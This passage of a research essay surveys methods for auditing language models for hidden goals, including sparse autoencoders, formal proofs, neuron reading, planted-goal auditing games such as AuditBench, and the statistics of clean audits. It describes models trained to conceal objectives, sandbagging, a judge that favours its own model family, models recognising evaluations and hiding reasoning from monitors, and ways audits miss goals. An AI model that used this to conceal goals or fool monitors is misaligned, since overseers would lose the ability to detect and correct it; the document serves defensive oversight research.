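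Their tests of existing SAEs are worrying for anyone who plans to monitor latents. They compared the 20 most active latents before and after changes of wording, and measured the overlap as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. In GPT-2's SAEs, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.13 after a language model rephrased the sentence. For Gemma 2 2B, the overlaps were higher, at 0.78 and 0.54. In one example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activated latents for workplace culture after a change of wording. Some of this instability comes from the model, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements. Still, a capable model under review might find wording that hides the favouritism from a monitor.

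Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to test ablation faithfulness. A circuit passes if its output stays close to the full network's when the rest of the network is set to any values it could take on some region of inputs. To check this, they give the verifier two linked copies of the network. One copy runs on an arbitrary input from the region and supplies the values outside the circuit, and the other uses those values while running the circuit on the test input. The verifier then tries to prove that the circuit's output can never differ from the full network's by more than a set tolerance.

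This answers two of the objections to VPD's worst-case search. A proof shows that no damaging ablation exists in the permitted range, whereas a search that finds none may have stopped too early. Because this range contains only values that the intact network can produce, a failure can't come from a combination of masks that would never occur in practice. But Hadad and colleagues tested the method on the standard image models of verification research, which are far smaller than a language model. Tiny changes were enough to make circuits chosen by sampling unfaithful in these models.

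### Proofs that use an interpretation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved guarantees for whole models over every possible input. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP block and 8,320 weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

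There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works. In these models, the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next lower number, and it copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that the model gets a sequence right by checking only simpler sequences made from its largest number, its last number and at most one other. Where the interpretation leaves something unexplained, the proof assumes the worst-case values.

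| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group the simpler sequences and assume the worst of each group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also use cheaper estimates of the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger when the interpretation matched the model more closely. The strength of the guarantee could therefore help measure how faithful an interpretation is, without anyone having to judge whether it sounds right.

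Even the 95.3% guarantee allows about 790,000 wrong answers, whereas the average model makes about 13,000. For a model this small, an auditor would do better to run every input. That quickly becomes impossible for longer sequences, because each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64. The computation needed to check only the simpler sequences grows much more slowly, with the square of the sequence length, but it also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even for a model with a single attention head, a vocabulary of 50,000 would give about 125 trillion combinations of three tokens.

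Small errors caused a more basic problem. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices by their largest rank-one piece, and each approximation was accurate. But they didn't know how the leftover errors combine, so their proof had to allow for the worst case. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The 1,000 small parts from the earlier example would raise the same problem, because a proof can't assume that they cancel without an explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

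Later work has tried to make the proofs easier to produce. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues on networks trained on group operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without lengthening the proof. But researchers still had to write each proof by hand. The 2026 paper shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at many layers.

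The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer. If e is the limit on the error at one layer, the limit at the next is

K × e + (new error)

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If K were 2 at every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 41 after 12 layers, even if no layer added anything new. For the full model, a 33-million-parameter network trained on children's stories, the crosscoder proof gives no useful guarantee. For a single MLP layer it does.

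Part of the new error comes from latents that affect the same neuron. A proof that treats each latent separately can't account for their interactions, which weakens the guarantee. The researchers found that the strongest latent supplied only about 30% of the total input to a typical neuron. A penalty during training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This is useful for a case like the judge that multiplies two harmless latents to compare writing styles, because a proof that treated the two separately would have a large error term at that layer.

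A proof also needs an exact claim to prove. Gross and colleagues' method works for any formally definable score, such as whether the judge gives the same grade when only the reviewed model's identity changes. "Has no hidden goal" is not such a score, so the auditor would have to replace it with a list of specific behaviours, and the proof would cover only those.

### More than one correct explanation

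A proof or a low KL can show that an explanation fits the network, but other explanations might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first listed every circuit that reproduced the network's output perfectly, and found many. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, each assigning different logical operations to its neurons. They then started with a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons whose values matched its steps, even after an intervention. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each matched the network in several places.

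An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's output should equal its second input, x₂. One component copies x₂, another copies x₁, and a third computes the XOR of x₁ and x₂. The XOR of the last two components' outputs is also x₂, because x₁ cancels out. The network therefore contains two separate circuits that give the right output on every input. If x₂ represents whether an answer is correct and x₁ represents whether its author resembles the judge, the first circuit does not use the resemblance, while the second uses it twice.

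Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be enough that it predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. That standard is reasonable when the explanation covers every input, as it does here. Both circuits give the same grade whatever the author's identity, so neither produces favouritism. The choice of explanation matters more when two explanations agree only on the inputs tested, because one may predict favouritism on an untested input while the other doesn't. It also matters if someone edits the network. The full network in the example contains a second copy of x₁ and a second copy of the XOR, and everything cancels except x₂. If a developer removed one copy of x₁, the grade would start to depend on the author's resemblance to the judge.

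An auditor who wants to show that a goal is absent therefore has to consider other explanations that fit the evidence. Such a search may be unable to find some goals, because cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviours in some networks that no feasible inspection would detect.

### Reading the network's own neurons

If decompositions leave remainders and vary between runs, one alternative is to study neurons directly. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this is possible and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find one of the original examples, an image-recognition circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers usually took this to mean that the network had stored the car feature there for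 later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

The essay attributes much of the apparent disorder in that network, InceptionV1, to its architecture and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

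Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately. About 90% of these ends had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A model with a million neurons has two million ends, so 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained ends.

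The November companion study by Tigges and colleagues, which reported the 2.9% rise in loss after pruning 92.2% of neuron activations, tested the written descriptions in more detail. In one test, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token. When the researchers ablated the neuron and put in these simulated values, they undid 73% of the damage they estimated could be undone. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

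These results are encouraging for an auditor because neurons avoid several problems with learned dictionaries. Neurons are the units the network computes with, so they don't change when someone trains another dictionary, and they leave no reconstruction error that could contain an undetected goal. But they cover only the MLP blocks, so the auditor has to examine the attention heads and embeddings by other means. If the auditor reads only the strong activations, the pruned ones also become an unexamined remainder, and the 2.9% rise in loss shows that they affect the model's predictions.

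All the neurons can be inspected, so the main risk is misreading them. Recursive generalization could make them harder to read correctly. A neuron that mainly responds to clear, well-organised answers might also come to respond to phrasing typical of the judge's own model family. A description of its main function would be accurate most of the time but would omit the part the auditor needed to know.

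Goodfire also gave an example of neurons working as a group. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much an experiment like this shows about a group. In one experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The chosen neurons had similar effects on reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions, the gap barely changed. Their activations were nearly the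 same on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. These results don't refute Goodfire's example, because Yavuz used smaller models and different neurons.

A second experiment used riddles that require two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each riddle and gave them the values they had on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each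 change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data.

*Position* lists two assumptions that researchers often leave unstated in experiments of this kind. They assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Yavuz's results give an auditor reason to check the first assumption. If a few neurons seem to produce the judge's favouritism, others may be able to produce it without them. The capital-city experiment suggests another check, replacing the neurons' values with those from reviews of unrelated models. If the grade changes only when the auditor sets the neurons to zero, they may have nothing to do with resemblance.

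### Large weights with no purpose

Even if every neuron or latent has a clear meaning, the connections between them may not. The parts of a transformer communicate through activations with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections have to share those dimensions too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argued in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this creates interference weights, connections that have no useful role or even do harm. They came to see these weights as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, rather than one prompt at a time.

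In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic measured such weights in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a transcoder to replace the MLP block of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They then multiplied out the model's matrices to get the direct effect of every token, position and latent on every latent and output token, and on the attention pattern. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", each connecting two labelled parts.

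The largest direct weight from the input token "IN" to any output token goes to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It usually does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. The weight connects two ordinary tokens, so a faulty dictionary isn't the cause. Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, an auditor who read the connections between them might still find many that mean nothing.

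Large weights can also cancel each other out. In one latent that detects line breaks in code, the largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text. Other inputs, which came through the attention heads, offset these almost exactly, so position had little effect on when the latent became active. An auditor who read only the direct weights would have overestimated the effect of position, even though those weights were correct.

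To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much KL divergence removing each one causes, averaged over about 537 million tokens. They then removed weights in order, starting with those that had the smallest estimated effect. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million weights, many times more than the original model has, and roughly half of those they sampled seemed to improve the predictions. They suspect that a better set of parts would need fewer connections, and they expect similar interference between the parts that APD and VPD find.

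This complicates the earlier advice to look for large weights that are never active. If an auditor finds a strong connection from a latent for sibling models to a passing grade, it could be meaningless interference, but a dormant goal would look much the same, since it would also have large weights and no effect on ordinary text. Removing the weights with the least effect would delete the goal along with the interference, without changing the loss.

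The auditor can at least test the connection directly. A virtual weight often has no effect because its output is never plausible when its input is active, as with "utions" after "IN". So the auditor could write reviews of sibling models in which a pass and a fail are about equally likely, then check whether removing the connection changes the grades. If it does, the connection can produce favouritism, whatever its original purpose. If it doesn't, the connection may still produce favouritism in response to a trigger that none of the reviews contained.

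## Testing the audit on models with a planted goal

An auditor who trains a good decomposition, reads every part of it and finds nothing still doesn't know how often the same procedure would miss a goal. The direct way to measure this is for a developer to train a hidden goal into some copies of a model, give other copies harmless training, and pass them all to auditors without revealing which is which. Without the harmless training, the auditors could succeed just by noticing that someone had altered a model. The detection rate is the share of planted goals that the auditors find, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless copies that they flag.

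### One goal and four teams

The best-known trial is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

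SAEs were among the auditors' tools. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting which latents became active. Marks and colleagues also used much simpler methods, including two that don't need access to activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue raw text with no chat format. In both cases the model is no longer answering as the assistant, so it may reveal things it learned to hide in that role. Because the auditors used several tools, the three successes don't show how much the SAEs added.

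Three successes in four attempts are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so we learn little about how often they would miss a different goal. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues hid models that deliberately underperform on tests, and auditors who saw only the models' outputs could not identify them.

### Fourteen behaviours and an automated auditor

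People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark for an AI agent, which can start each game with no memory of the last. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 documents that describe it.

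Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, which would make the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to, either on examples of answers that don't reveal it or with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original revealing answers. Each of 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, giving 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and it could chat with the model in every attempt. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

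| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one simple sampling method | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor chooses. "Scaffolded" means that a second model writes many varied inputs for the method and runs them all, instead of leaving this to the agent. The agent needed this help, since it didn't use plain text completion at all in two thirds of the attempts that offered it.

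For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 generic prompts, collected the most active latents at layer 50, and kept the tokens where those latents shared a theme. The agent gained little from this tool on any type of model, though it did much better on one individual model, which is sceptical of AI regulation. It identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in eight when it could see latents for AI governance and criticism of governments. Two of the scaffolded methods each succeeded in 15.

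The failure on the model that fakes coding solutions is more informative about what limits the SAEs. The SAE revealed relevant latents, for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tested for faked solutions. The dictionary hadn't missed anything, and a more capable auditor might have done better with the same latents. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to need less help from scaffolding as they improve.

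The planted behaviour closest to the judge's favouritism is called contextual optimism. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this, probably because they collected activations on generic prompts, which don't mention Anthropic and so left the behaviour dormant. When the agent could sample many user messages from the model, the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor could try the same thing on the judge by having it generate examples of the submissions it grades.

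The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had learned from examples not to reveal it. The agent succeeded on 22.2% of attempts when the model had been trained on demonstrations and with KTO. On those models, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chatting.

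AuditBench can't measure a false alarm rate because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent is told to identify that behaviour, so it never has to decide whether a model is clean. An auditor who must consider that a model may be clean has a harder problem. If that auditor could also list ten suspicions per model, some would sound plausible even for a harmless model.

### Searching what a shared dictionary leaves out

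In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) planted goals to test an unusual use of SAEs. They trained one SAE, which they call an atlas, to reconstruct the activations of four language models at once. For a fifth model, they kept the atlas's latents fixed and fitted only a new decoder. They then trained a second SAE on whatever the atlas failed to reconstruct. A goal peculiar to the fifth model should appear in this second SAE, separate from what language models have in common.

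Wu and Che planted three goals, one at a time, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The goals were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to work the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. They then ranked the latents of the second SAE by how much more active they were on answers that showed the goal than on ordinary ones. A latent for the planted goal ranked first in every run. On the Mistral model, the best such latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder trained on a pair of models. Subtracting the top six directions as the model wrote cut the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to zero, but it could also make the answers generic.

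This view of the remainder is more hopeful than the one in earlier sections, because it makes the unexplained part of an activation the first place to look. But Wu and Che trained the second SAE on answers in which the model was already pursuing its goal, and they ranked its latents by comparing those answers with ones in which it wasn't. An auditor who could sort answers that way would already know about the goal. The ordinary SAE also did better than its result suggests, because anyone who read its top 20 latents would have found the goal too.

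Wu and Che point out another limit. A mechanism shared by every model used to build the atlas will count as normal. If all four models favour others that resemble them, for example, the judge's favouritism could be among the shared latents, and a search of the remainder would miss it.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs on models with planted behaviours. They found "little valid signal" and left the SAEs out of their main results.

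None of the main results in these studies comes from an end-to-end SAE, a Matryoshka SAE or a weight decomposition. Those methods have scores for KL divergence, absorption or resistance to ablation, but these scores can't be converted into a detection rate. Matryoshka training would probably reduce the misses that absorption causes, though in AuditBench the agent often failed for other reasons.

An auditor could begin to fill this gap, because the AuditBench models are public and it would be practical to train a Matryoshka or end-to-end SAE on one of the smaller versions, which are based on Qwen 3 14B. A test of VPD would need planted goals simple enough for a very small model to learn, because the largest language model that its developers have fully decomposed is about 200 times smaller than Qwen 3 14B.

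### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that an audit detects 80% of hidden goals and gives a false alarm on 5% of models without one. Suppose too that, before the audit, the company thought there was a 10% chance that its judge had a hidden goal. Out of 1,000 such judges, 100 would have a goal, and the audit would miss 20 of them. It would correctly clear 855 of the other 900. The chance that a judge with a clean result has a goal is therefore

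20/(20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

In general, if the prior probability is π, the miss rate is m and the false alarm rate is a, the chance is

πm/(πm + (1 − π)(1 − a))

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the company had started with a prior of 50%, the same clean audit would have left a 17% chance of a goal.

The result also depends on m, which varies widely in AuditBench. With a 10% prior and the same assumed false alarm rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has the goal to 4.7% if the detection rate is 58.0%, the best in the benchmark. If the detection rate is 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8.3%, and the company would have learned very little from the audit.

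A second audit may help. If it has the same error rates as the one in the example, and its errors are independent of the first audit's, two clean results reduce the 10% to 0.5%. If it misses the same goals and raises the same false alarms, it adds nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that different tools miss different behaviours. An agent that could only chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users in only 17. With summaries from Petri, a program that stages long test conversations, the figures were 37 and 41 respectively. Repeating the same audit helps less, because a behaviour it missed once is more likely than average to be one it usually misses.

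So far the miss rate has been an assumption. An auditor has to estimate it from a limited number of planted models, and even a perfect score leaves a lot of room. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of detecting all ten of ten planted goals is (1 − m)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten successes in ten are therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With a 26% miss rate, the formula gives a 2.9% chance that a judge with a clean result has a goal, which is worse than in the opening example. To get from a 10% prior to one chance in 1,000, the auditor would need a miss rate below about 0.9%. Showing that would take about 350 planted models with no misses.

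The 350 models should also have different goals. If an auditor found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, and each model counted as a separate trial, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 5%. But the models have only 14 different behaviours between them. If success depends mainly on the behaviour, 14 is the better number of trials to use, and the limit rises to 19%.

The planted goal also has to be present in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) started with 13 of the Qwen models from AuditBench and, before testing its method, checked whether each model showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. An audit that found nothing in one of the other six might have been roughly right. The new method worked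 on all seven, which is encouraging but still allows a miss rate of up to 35%.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

These calculations apply to the company's judge only if auditors detect natural goals about as often as planted ones. Planted goals may well be easier to find, because researchers usually add them by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's internal representations. A goal that emerged gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

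Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most methods added the quirk to a finished model. The most realistic one repeated a stage of the model's ordinary training, with the quirk worked into the data.

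One of their auditing tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its average accuracy was 41.1% on the directly trained models, but only 10.8% on those that acquired the quirk during the repeated stage. The researchers also trained fresh models on the answers of quirky ones. The oracle averaged 16.3% on these, and about 5% when the quirky model had acquired its own quirk through the realistic method. An auditor could therefore measure a detection rate of 41% or 5% for much the same behaviour, depending on who planted it and how.

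Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks acquired even earlier in training to be harder still to detect, though they didn't test this. They also got their best results by comparing a quirky model with the original. If the judge's favouritism arose in ordinary training, there may be no clean version of the judge to compare it with.

However, planted goals can be harder to find than natural ones in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. A judge whose bias arose by accident has had no such training, so it might disclose the bias when asked. This is less reassuring if the judge is capable enough to infer that it should hide the bias.

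Realistic training doesn't always make a quirk harder to detect. Minder and colleagues had found that unrelated training data dilutes the traces that planting leaves, but when Szablewski and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Their models are probably too small for anything like deliberate deception, so the figures may not carry over to a large judge.

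Most studies don't report enough about their planted models to settle the question. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism, meaning a model with a planted behaviour, should reliably show that behaviour but otherwise remain as capable as the original. For the model from the 2025 auditing game, it lists a published rate for the target behaviour, but no published measure of the model's knowledge, its general chat ability, or how natural its reasoning and activations are. If planting the behaviour had damaged the model in some obvious way, auditors could have used the damage as a clue.

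*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps an agent predict a model's behaviour, concludes that nobody yet knows whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Until this is known, an audit's failures are more informative than its successes. An audit that misses a quirk planted in the easiest way is unlikely to be reliable on a real goal. One that finds it has passed only an easy test, and the auditor should repeat the test with the planting methods that Szablewski and colleagues found hardest for audits. For the judge, the auditor would mix favouritism into an ordinary stage of its training, then train fresh copies on the biased judge's grades, and use the lowest detection rate in the calculation.

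### What developers and evaluators claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an absence claim about deployed models, that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be pervasive in them. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how the company trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each uses a weaker phrase, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is legitimate if they could fail for different reasons, like the two independent audits in the earlier calculation. Combining them adds less support if one fact, such as models recognising when they are being tested, could undermine several of them.

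The report makes a different claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which would include the judge's favouritism. It says the expected harm is low, which could be true even if such misalignment exists. It also acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

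METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, published an outside assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted its detection rate, meaning they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

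METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so its agreement is not a second audit. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions, and METR says that its conclusions did not change.

In the December update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey writes that monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text are already in use, but that the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey also says that models now do more reasoning without writing it down, citing Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

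The team's investigations of real incidents, including cyberattacks by models and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, are valuable, but they start from misbehaviour that someone has already noticed. Even if the team's tools explained every known incident, an auditor wouldn't know how often those tools miss a goal that isn't yet visible in a model's behaviour.
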